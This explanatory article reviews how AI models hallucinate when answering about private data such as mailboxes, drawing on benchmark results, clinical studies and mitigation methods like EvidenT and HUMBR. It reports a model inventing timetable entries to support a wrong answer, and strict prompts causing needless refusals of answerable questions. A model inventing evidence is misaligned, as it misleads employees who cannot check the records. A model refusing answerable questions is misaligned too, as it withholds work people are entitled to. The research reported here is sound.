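Some questions ask the model to report what it can see, such as how many objects are in a room. Others ask what will happen next, such as which squares will still be passable after a flood spreads. Error rates were very different:

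| Model | Reporting what it sees | Predicting what happens |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% |

The best models rarely misreported the information they were given. GPT-5.5 got 0.9% of such questions wrong when the information was a long log of computer commands. But Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got 22.7% wrong on chess positions, although these questions asked things like whether a piece was defended, which takes more than reading the board.

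Extended reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate in reporting from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised it in prediction from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that thinking longer about an open-ended prediction gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

The format of the information also affected the error rate. GPT-4o-mini's overall error rate was 18.8% when it received the map as a list of objects and 39.5% when it received a drawing made of text characters. A price table that loses its columns when a program converts an email to plain text might cause similar errors.

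*HalluWorld* defines hallucination more broadly than the strict rule, counting wrong predictions as well as misreported facts. But the gap between the two kinds of question applies to a test mailbox too. "What price did Dana offer?" requires the model to read off a number, and a current model will probably get it right. "Can we still sign on time if Legal needs another three days?" requires it to combine two emails and work out a consequence. A developer who tests only the first kind will measure a low hallucination rate that doesn't apply to the second.

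## Why the definition matters for email and other private business data

A developer can check an assistant's answers about a test mailbox because the developer wrote the emails in it. When an employee asks about a real mailbox, such as whether Dana asked for a call on Monday, the only way to check the answer is to read the messages, which the employee was using the assistant to avoid. If someone asks a chatbot when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, the answer will probably be right, and a search engine can confirm it in seconds.

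### What a model knows about someone else's mailbox

The tolerant rule accepts unsourced claims that are true, so its appeal depends on how often a model is right without the records. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *EnronQA*. They used emails from Enron, an American energy company, which a federal regulator released in 2003 during an investigation. Their test has 528,304 questions, all written by a language model, about 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes.

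Two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, checked each question. They first read the email and had to agree on the answer, then each tried to answer without the email. If either succeeded without it, the question was too easy to guess or the model had memorised the answer, so the program rewrote the question and tried again. This second check is useful for any test mailbox. For example, "Did Legal look at the contract?" is a poor test question because a model can answer "yes" without reading anything and often be right.

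Without any emails, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered fewer than 5% of the finished Enron questions, while models can score above 60% on some popular public benchmarks without documents. The score is low partly because Llama had helped to remove the questions it could answer. Real employees also ask questions that a model could guess, such as whether payment is due in 30 days. But another result suggests that the difference between public and private questions is real. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, Llama did better with no document than with a search that found the right one less than 85% of the time, whereas searching always helped on the Enron questions.

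The best complete system in the study, GPT-4o with a keyword search that returned five emails, answered 81.2% of the questions correctly. Ryan and colleagues measured accuracy but not hallucination, so the other 18.8% could include inventions, misreadings and refusals. The search missed the right email for 12.5% of the questions, which may explain many of the failures but doesn't show what the model wrote in those cases.

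### Errors that only a reader of the records can see

A chatbot's mistake about a company's suppliers is harder to correct than one about a famous novel, which anyone can read. Only people with access to the company's records can correct it, and they have to read enough of the records to notice it.

A medical example shows how hard an invented detail can be to spot. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. One AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but the full record said this was because the patient had tolerated the smaller dose. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worsening control. A rater caught the error by checking the whole record. The clinicians' own summaries contained about as many inaccuracies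 as the AI-written ones (12 against 11).

Reviewers can also be less careful with text that reads well. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed less of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI-written ones. The hospital had two people checking, while the employee who asks about Northwind probably has nobody to check the answer.

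People may then act on what they read. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading a chatbot's summary of positive reviews, compared with 52% after reading the reviews themselves. These figures measure stated shopping intentions, and the summaries probably influenced people by changing emphasis as well as by inventing details. In the Northwind example, someone might sign the contract because the assistant wrote that Legal had approved it.

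### When the reader has already seen the original

An experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, posted in September 2026, suggests that a wrong summary of Dana's email could mislead even an employee who read the email yesterday. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched one of two 25-second animations in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. One or two days later, the participants read a summary of the clip and took a 12-question test with two choices per question.

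Among participants whose summary had the right sign, 83.6% answered the question about it correctly, compared with only 44.8% of those whose summary had the wrong sign. The analysis covered 328 people, so 44.8% could easily be chance on a two-choice question. The participants hadn't forgotten the whole scene, since 96.6% remembered whether it was day or night.

A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose a share *a* of people answer with whatever sign the summary gave, and everyone else relies on memory and is right with probability *r*. Then:

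*a* + (1 − *a*)*r* = 0.836

(1 − *a*)*r* = 0.448

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a* ≈ 0.39, so *r* ≈ 0.73. On these assumptions, about two in five people accepted the summary's version, whether because their memory had changed or because they trusted the text more than their memory.

The researchers had edited the wrong sign into the summaries, so the experiment shows how such an error affects readers, not how often models make it. They also asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. That figure doesn't apply to email summaries, because describing a video is a different task, but the effect on memory might, because it depends on the reader.

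A related study is closer to the case of email because participants read the original material. The researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told Deccan Herald that participants who received misleading AI summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information from their reading, and were less confident about what they remembered. An employee can open the email again, but has little reason to if the summary matches what they now remember.

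### Testing the case for the strict rule

A live assistant can't apply the tolerant rule directly, because it doesn't know which of its unsourced claims are true. It has to show them or withhold them. Let *v* be the share that are true, *b* the benefit of showing a true one and *c* the cost of showing a false one. Showing them is worthwhile only if

*v* · *b* > (1 − *v*) · *c*

If 60% of these claims are true, as on an easy public benchmark, they do more good than harm overall when the benefit of a true claim is more than two thirds of the harm from a false one. If 5% are true, as on EnronQA, the benefit has to be more than 19 times the harm. That 5% is probably too low for everyday questions, but even at 30% the benefit would have to be more than twice the harm.

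The benefit *b* is also small for private facts, so little is lost by applying the strict rule to them. A careful employee will check the payment term in the contract before relying on it, just as they would if the assistant had answered, "I found no payment term in these emails." The cost *c* can be large if someone pays late or signs too early.

The argument is weaker for other things that employees want from an assistant.

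Arithmetic is the easiest case, because a correct calculation follows from the records. The difficulty is knowing whether the assistant has all the records it needs, since a total is supported only if the retrieved text covers everything being counted. *EmailBench*, a test from Microsoft (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), includes a request to work out what percentage of each sender's emails are unread. No single email contains that figure, but the whole mailbox supports it. If a search returns only 20 messages, the assistant can calculate the percentages correctly for those 20 and still be wrong about the mailbox.

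Some developers ban all calculated values. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. A correct average of recorded temperatures would pass the strict rule, but the developers treated these averages as hallucinations. They told the model to add no new values or inferences and had nurses confirm every note. They still found the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for this task and displayed the recorded vital signs directly. They found the model more reliable at picking out findings from written reports.

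The strict rule would exclude some helpful explanations. If Dana's contract has an indemnity clause, an employee may reasonably ask what that means, but the emails won't explain it, so the answer has to come from model memory. A better policy is to allow general knowledge for the meaning of common terms and require the records for anything about Northwind. An assistant could then write, "An indemnity clause usually makes one side cover certain losses of the other. I found nothing in these emails about what yours covers."

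### Ordinary words with private meanings

That policy has a gap, because companies often give ordinary words their own meanings. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, April 2026) shows how much this matters with a benchmark in which three models answered questions about a retail database with 25 tables. For each question, a model received the table definitions and wrote one database query. A program ran the query, and another model compared the result with the correct one. In a second round, the models also received a short document that an analyst had written about the company's terms and conventions.

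| Model | Table definitions only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% correct | 67.7% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% correct | 68.7% correct |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% correct | 68.7% correct |

The scores cover 99 questions. Without the document, models often misread the word "sales", which in this database means online sales unless the question says otherwise. The stock table holds a separate count for each day, and models often added these counts together, which made the stock look roughly a thousand times too large. They also took "last quarter" to mean the last quarter before today, although the data ends in 2009.

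A simple test of support can miss these errors. The wrong stock figure came from the database, so a detector that looks for the number in the query result will find it. But the sentence "We have this many in stock" doesn't follow from the data, because the query added up the wrong things. An employee who sees only the final sentence has no sign of the mistake.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev subtitle their paper a benchmark of "accuracy and hallucination", but they report only accuracy and leave a separate hallucination rate to future work. They cite an earlier study by Rumiantsau and others on private marketing data, in which defining the business terms cut hallucinations on reasoning tasks from 48.3% to 8.4%. Rumiantsau and Fokeev both work for Cube, which sells software for defining such terms. They also chose some of the benchmark's questions because answering them depended on the database's conventions,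 which the document then explained, so a large improvement was likely. With the document in the prompt, nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

An assistant should explain "indemnity" from general knowledge if necessary, but look up what the company means by "sales", "active customer" or "end of quarter". If nobody has written the meaning down, the assistant should ask the employee.

### What changes in a conversation

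Employees usually ask several questions in a row, and models seem to make more mistakes in such conversations. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same problems in two forms. In the isolated form, the model received a question and the data needed to answer it. In the dialogue form, the same data arrived as search results during a conversation with a travel assistant, and the question was the user's last message. The eight tasks, each with 100 examples, included pricing a group's train tickets and finding restaurants open at a certain time.

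Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly above 0.70 because it often tried to write code instead of answering. Scores fell substantially in the dialogue form, for both large and small models.

Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to find out why. Combining all the user's messages into one raised the scores, and adding a few turns of conversation to the isolated problems lowered them. Removing the search tools often helped. About half the models did worse when simply told to act as a friendly travel assistant. The models also wrote much shorter answers in dialogue, even without being asked to, so they did less of the working that had helped them on the isolated problems. Models that reason separately before they answer may do better, but the researchers considered them too slow and expensive for this kind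 of conversation and didn't test them.

Some of the errors were hallucinations by any definition. In one case, a user asked which restaurants were open on Thursday from 15:30 to 19:30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that La Mimosa was closed on Thursdays, although the search result in the same conversation showed that it was open. The user would have unknowingly ruled out a suitable restaurant.

Pressure to give a complete answer can also lead a model to invent evidence. In one conversation, the search returned a timetable with trains every 60 minutes, but Qwen3 30B answered "every 30 minutes". It then listed the departures, adding a false one between each pair of real ones so that the list matched its answer. The timetable contradicted these extra trains, so they were more than unsourced. Similarly, an assistant that starts with "Yes, Legal has approved it" could go on to invent the date of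 the approval.

The benchmark's scores measure whether answers were correct. The researchers describe invented data as one of eight common kinds of failure but don't count the cases, so the benchmark doesn't provide a hallucination rate. The results show that conversation makes the task harder, but they don't show what happens after a mistake, because the earlier turns in every conversation were free of errors.

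### A question that takes an error for granted

After the model makes a mistake, the employee's next question often assumes that the mistaken claim is true. Suppose the model wrongly says that Dana asked for a call on Monday, and the employee asks, "What does Dana want to discuss?" The model should search again and report that no email found so far mentions a call. A more natural continuation is "Dana probably wants to discuss clause 7." The word "probably" makes the topic sound uncertain, but the answer still presents the call as fact.

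A judge can catch this error by counting only records as evidence, not the assistant's earlier answers. But the earlier answer is still in the model's prompt and can still influence it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives an example from agents that store notes on earlier tasks. The notes had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a weekly total. A new problem used similar wording but explicitly excluded the doubling and required only the total, which was 61. The agent answered 122, even though it also worked out that 61 was correct. This is one case from a set of arithmetic problems, but it suggests that a model can follow a wrong note even when it has the information to reject it.

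*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* shows that models don't always accept a false premise. An assistant's own earlier statement may be harder for it to question, because the employee now repeats it as something they both know.

Conversation can also strengthen the employee's belief. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that witnesses of an event formed more false memories when a chatbot asked them misleading questions than when a survey did. The researchers suggest that one reason was the chatbot's immediate feedback, such as telling a witness that a wrong answer was correct. An assistant that replies "Yes, on Monday" gives the same kind of confirmation.

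The error can eventually get into the records. If the employee asks the assistant to draft a message confirming Monday's call and then sends it, the mailbox will contain an email about the call. When a colleague asks about Northwind next week, the search may return that email. The answer "We confirmed a call with Dana for Monday" would then pass the strict rule because the retrieved text supports it, although Dana never asked for a call. The strict rule can't catch an invention once somebody has saved it as a record, just as it can't catch false claims in a deceptive email, so the assistant has to apply it to the first answer.

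### What tests of workplace assistants show

Singh and colleagues tested complete email assistants on 206 requests, such as sorting messages into folders or preparing for a meeting. The synthetic mailbox held 65 messages based on themes from the Enron collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of eight model configurations but passed only 33.5% of the requests, although 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without a failure. A request can still fail when every tool call runs, because a search may return the wrong emails or the assistant may complete only four steps of a five-step job.

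The 33.5% is not a measure of hallucination. "No hallucination" is one of seven things the judging model could check, and it has no separate score. It means that an answer contains no invented data that is absent from the mailbox, which is the strict rule with the whole mailbox as the permitted source. The judge also saw at most 200 characters of each tool call's result, so it would have had trouble spotting many inventions.

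GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 requests without using any tool. If a model described a mailbox in one of those responses, it was guessing, because it hadn't opened the mailbox. Some of the responses may have been refusals, though, and the counts don't separate refusals from guesses.

The test had faults that make its results harder to interpret. The assistants lacked the tools for some tasks, and 30 requests named a user other than the mailbox's owner. When Singh and colleagues left out the 54 requests affected by problems like these, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell to 28.3%, so the faults don't obviously explain the low scores. For the request about unread percentages, a checking program searched the answer for computer notation as literal text, which no sensible answer would contain. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

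Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a medRxiv preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues measured hallucination in a tool that summarises patient records in a group of seven hospitals. They built a detector that split summaries into single facts and checked each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or on average about seven of the 60 facts in each summary.

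Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, which is stronger than the evidence supports. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of facts in a check of only five summaries. If the same error rate applied throughout, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every error was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every error was a missed hallucination. The rate also depends on whether the detector compared facts with the full record or only with the notes the tool used, which the article doesn't specify. The tool used only 5.8% of a patient's notes on average, so a fact with no support in those notes might still have support elsewhere in the record.

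The same tool often produced a different summary when asked again, and only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. In some of the other pairs, both summaries may have been equally accurate but included different details from a long record. Even then, a doctor who reads one won't know what the other would have included. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

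*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes another medical study that found a much lower rate. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They considered 44% of these hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the studies counted different things in different tasks.

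Errors in summaries don't always lead to harm. epocrates (2026) covers a study in which physicians reported on the safety of AI-written hospital summaries, and the researchers concluded that such tools could be used with minimal risk. Those physicians were reviewing summaries in their own field, so they were better protected against errors than an employee asking about a contract they haven't read.

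## Ways to keep an answer to its source

When a check finds a claim with no support, the assistant can delete it, search again, tell the employee that the records don't answer the question, or keep the claim and mark it as general knowledge. Each option applies a definition of hallucination. The table shows the result of each option for the two true but unsourced claims in the Northwind answer.

| Option | Northwind is based in Leeds (5) | Payment is due in 30 days (6) | Definition in practice |
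|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | No mention of Leeds | No mention of payment | Strict rule |
| Search again | A supplier record gives the address | The contract gives the term | Strict rule, with more retrieved text |
| Admit the gap | "These emails don't give Northwind's address" | "I found no payment term in these emails" | Strict rule, since the search supports the new sentence |
| Keep and mark it | "Northwind is based in Leeds (general knowledge, not from your emails)" | "Suppliers often ask for payment in 30 days, but I found no term for Northwind" | Tolerant rule, for common or public knowledge |

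The best option depends on what the employee asked. The employee didn't ask where Northwind is, so deleting the sentence about Leeds loses nothing. The payment term matters to a renewal, so deleting it silently would hide a gap. The assistant should search again and tell the employee if it still finds nothing.

The new search should use the question rather than the claim. A search for "payment due in 30 days" could return another supplier's contract, which might seem to confirm the claim. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes training a model to search, read the results and search again until it has finished the task. Each round takes time, so a developer has to set a limit and decide what the assistant does when it reaches that limit.

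The model can mark the claim about Leeds as general knowledge, but doing the same for the payment term would be misleading, because the model could only have guessed it. The sentence in the table avoids this by making a claim about suppliers in general instead.

Some products decide for the user whether answers can draw on the model's general knowledge. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, chat responses draw only on the sources that the user has uploaded. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building assistants, has a setting called "Allow ungrounded responses". Microsoft describes an assistant that, with general knowledge on, uses both the company's sources and the model's knowledge, and falls back on the model when the company's sources have no answer. Turning the setting off doesn't always work. A Microsoft support note describes a customer whose assistant kept mixing in learned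 knowledge afterwards, and says that the setting "may not be functioning as intended".

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Deleting suspect claims from an answer can remove good material too. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and had a language model estimate the probability that the source supported each one. They then applied the repairs to the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5.

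One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source included the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both facts. The second method replaced the claim with the matching sentence from the source, and the third had a model rewrite it as "She could face 15 years in prison." If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system could delete the claim instead.

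Three language models then judged the repaired answers:

| Repair | Claims kept | Still hallucinated, Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the hallucination rates they reported mean little. Human annotators found no hallucination in 176 of these answers, yet even the most lenient judge, Qwen, labeled 74% of those as hallucinated before any repair.

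The bigger problem is the step that picks claims for repair. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, it flagged 1,035 that overlapped a marked hallucination and 1,549 that didn't. Deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove more good claims than bad ones, unless the annotators missed many hallucinations. The repair system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers.

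Replacing a claim can also fail. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its overwhelming menu. The new sentence was supported by the source but answered a different question. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired answers were useful, and they warn that a system can improve its hallucination score by deleting more.

### Checking the evidence before writing

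EvidenT, the Bloomberg assistant that Kabra and colleagues describe, checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. It grew out of a month-long pilot in which 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to an ordinary RAG assistant. The prompt limited the model to the retrieved documents and required the reply "Not sufficient information to answer" when they weren't enough, but the model still made unsupported claims and invented links. Even when it cited the right document, people sometimes struggled to find the relevant text.

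The new system works in four steps:

1. It searches several internal collections and combines the results.
2. A language model copies out relevant passages word for word, giving the web address of the document for each.
3. A program compares each passage with the document it cites, and keeps, trims, reassigns or drops it.
4. A second call to the language model writes the answer from the passages that remain, with citations.

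The comparison in step 3 uses every run of five consecutive words. If *G*₅(*p*) is the collection of five-word sequences in passage *p*, and *G*₅(*d*) is the same for document *d*, then:

overlap(*p*, *d*) = |*G*₅(*p*) ∩ *G*₅(*d*)| / |*G*₅(*p*)|

Suppose Dana's email contains the sentence "We can offer 12 months for $48,000 if you sign by Friday." It has 12 words and so eight five-word sequences. The program would treat four possible passages like this:

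| Extracted passage | Cited document | Overlap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's sentence | Dana's email | 8/8 = 1 | Keep, because the overlap is above 0.7 |
| Dana's sentence plus "with payment due in 30 days" | Dana's email | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 | Trim to the matching part |
| Dana's sentence | The colleague's email | 0 | Reassign to Dana's email |
| "Payment is due in 30 days" | Dana's email | 0 | Drop, because no retrieved email matches |

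Trimming suits the errors that Kabra and colleagues saw, since passages often began accurately and then diverged from the document. Reassignment was also useful, because the smaller of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B, attached the wrong address in 24% of cases, and the larger, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 13.5%.

The 0.7 threshold leaves a gap. One wrong word affects at most five of the five-word sequences, and a passage of *n* words has *n* − 4 of them. The overlap is therefore at least

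1 − 5/(*n* − 4)

which is above 0.7 for any passage of 21 words or more. A long passage could give the price as $84,000 and pass unchanged. With the larger model, Kabra and colleagues report that the filter cut partly unsupported passages from 10.7% to 0.6%, but they define "partly unsupported" by the same threshold, so the figure would miss this error. Raising the threshold to 0.9 only moves the limit to 55 words, and it reduced the share of passages kept from 91% to 81%. A separate check that every number, date and name appears in the source would be better. Mulakkayala and colleagues used one on their replacements and rewrites.

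Kabra and colleagues tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot and compared it with a prompt that asks for citations and one that requires a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Cites a correct document: smaller model | Larger model | Has an invented citation: smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for citations | 52% | 73% | 31% | 18% |
| Require one after every sentence | 47% | 71% | 54% | 23% |
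| EvidenT | 77% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring more citations made the models invent more of them, especially the smaller model. EvidenT's rate of zero is fairly convincing, but with 500 questions the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

Both measures cover only which documents an answer cites, so neither shows whether its claims are supported. A document counts as "correct" if experts listed it as sufficient to answer the question, and the answer needs to cite only one such document. Kabra and colleagues also report that nearly all the wording in EvidenT's answers appears in the cited documents, but that comparison seems to include the extracted passages, which the program has already matched to the documents.

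The last step could therefore still add "payable in 30 days" to Dana's offer, and the answer would pass both measures because it cites Dana's email. Kabra and colleagues rejected using a detector to check the finished answer because they considered such checks too slow for live use. Their own system takes about 12 seconds per question, two more than the ordinary system. Their system highlights the cited text in the original document, so an employee who clicks through can see that the email contains no payment term.

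More than 200 employees used the system over five months. Positive ratings for helpfulness were 28% higher than for the ordinary assistant, ratings for relevance rose by 19%, and 90% of users kept using the system. Kabra and colleagues caution that factors such as the interface and search quality also affect these figures. Employees can also rate an answer positively even if it contains an invented payment term.

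### Telling the model not to make things up

In EvidenT's last step, only the prompt stops the model from adding claims, and its instructions partly conflict. For simple factual questions, the prompt tells the model to summarise related information if the documents don't contain the answer, and its examples do this without mentioning the gap. A later instruction for all questions tells the model to begin by stating that the documentation doesn't answer the question. If the documents don't give a payment date, the model could respond to "When is payment due?" in either way.

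Clearer instructions help some models, but can also make them refuse questions they could answer. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts in Honoré de Balzac's fiction and asked four models 30 questions at a time. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that follows from the text. The stricter prompt added "Don't make it up" and told the models to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing.

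In this table, "avoids invention" is the paper's faithfulness score, which is 100% if the model makes nothing up. "Finds facts" is the share of questions about stated facts that the model answered correctly. Both are averages over texts of different lengths.

| Model | Avoids invention: standard | Strict | Finds facts: standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% | 89.8% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
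| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7% | 91.2% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 87.0% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 78.8% |

The strict prompt helped DeepSeek more than it hurt and made almost no difference to Gemini or Claude. ChatGPT-5-mini improved the most at avoiding invention but found fewer stated facts, particularly in long texts. At its maximum input of 272,000 tokens, it found 89% of stated facts with the standard prompt and 72% with the strict one. Two short emails are much easier to search, so the drop would probably be smaller for an email assistant. Some of the strict prompt's benefit may come from giving the model an approved way to decline, which the standard prompt lacked.

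Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the records can answer. Let *a* be that share, and treat the invention score as the share of unanswerable questions that the model handles correctly. On the average figures, the strict prompt gives ChatGPT-5-mini more correct responses overall only if

15.7 × (1 − *a*) > 6.1 × *a*

or when *a* is below 72%. At the maximum length, the gain and the loss are both 17 points, so *a* has to be below 50%. This counts an invention and a needless refusal as equally bad. For payment terms and legal approval an invention is usually worse, which favours the strict prompt.

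Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refuses every question would score 100% for avoiding invention. A developer should therefore test an instruction both on questions that can be answered from the test mailbox and on questions that can't, and report the two results separately.

### Training a model to copy

A developer can also train the model to stay close to the source's wording. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that the models in RAGTruth that copied more from the retrieved text also hallucinated less when answering questions. They measured copying in two ways. For an answer of |*A*| tokens that contains copied fragments *f*:

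coverage = (1/|*A*|) Σ |*f*|

density = (1/|*A*|) Σ |*f*|²

Coverage is the share of the answer that is copied from the source, while density gives extra weight to long fragments. A ten-token answer copied in one piece has a coverage of 1 and a density of 10. If it consists of five two-token fragments, coverage is still 1 but density is only 2. The difference matters because a model can build a false sentence entirely out of short pieces of the source.

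Long and colleagues tried three prompts that encourage copying. The results below are for DeepSeek V3, averaged over three datasets. The faithfulness scores come from two automatic support checkers, and lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Method | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Copy relevant sentences and put them in order | 91.0 | 40.3 |
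| Do the same, but add short linking phrases | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Write, get feedback on copying and other qualities, and revise | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Adding linking phrases lowered faithfulness by about ten points, even though the phrases weren't supposed to introduce facts. In "Legal still has to check clause 7, so Northwind set a Friday deadline", both statements are supported, but the word "so" adds an explanation that is in neither email.

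The researchers then used answers like these to train smaller models to prefer copying, with only 365 training examples. On FaithEval, a test whose documents contain deliberately false statements, a trained Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer in the document 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method. Of the training examples, 241 came from FaithEval, though not from the questions used in the test. On ConFiQA, a separate set of altered documents, the model scored between 72% and 84% on the three parts, while the competing methods scored 50% or less.

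Copying from the source is useful when a contract gives 45 days and the model is inclined to write 30. However, Long and colleagues warn that the model may also reproduce errors from the source. For an extraction function, copying works best for prices, dates and conditions, where a small change of wording can change the meaning. The model still has to convert "Friday" to a date and calculate the monthly cost, which isn't in any email.

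### Choosing the answer that most samples agree on

Another method generates many answers and picks the one most like the rest. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe a system called HUMBR that drafts interpretations of regulations at Meta. Four models each write four answers, with different amounts of randomness in the choice of words. The system scores every pair of answers, *y* and *y*′, for similarity:

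*U*(*y*, *y*′) = 0.65 × similarity of meaning + 0.35 × similarity of wording

The system compares the meaning of two answers using vectors, much as a search does, and their wording using the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. It then chooses the answer with the highest average similarity to the other 15. If that average is below 0.8, the system gives no answer.

Like the consistency checks that some detectors use, the method assumes that correct answers resemble one another while hallucinations differ, so it would miss an invented "30 days" that appears in most of the answers. Fang and colleagues calculate the risk of a wrong majority and allow for one model repeating its own mistakes, but they treat different models as independent, so the calculation leaves out mistakes that all four models tend to make.

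The score may stay high even when the answers disagree. If two 80-word answers differ only in whether they give the payment term as 30 or 45 days, 79 of the 80 words match in order, so their wording is 99% similar. Their meaning vectors would probably be close too. The average could easily stay above 0.8 while the answers split evenly between the two terms. Comparing individual claims would reveal the split, but HUMBR compares whole answers.

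The selection step never compares an answer with the source. In a blind review at Meta, legal experts preferred HUMBR's interpretation to a human-written one in 30 of 37 comparisons. HUMBR's drafts contradicted the regulation less often than the human drafts (2.5% against 4.7%), but reviewers marked more of them for "uncited references" (25.2% against 12.4%). Fang and colleagues explain that many of these were numbers the model had calculated from the text. A correct calculation would pass the strict rule, so the 25.2% overstates the number of unsupported claims. The review also didn't include single answers from the same models, so it doesn't show how much the selection step changed either rate.

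Low agreement is still a useful warning, and a developer can respond by sending the answer to a person or searching again. The chosen answer needs to be compared with the retrieved text even when agreement is high, because high agreement isn't evidence that the text supports it.
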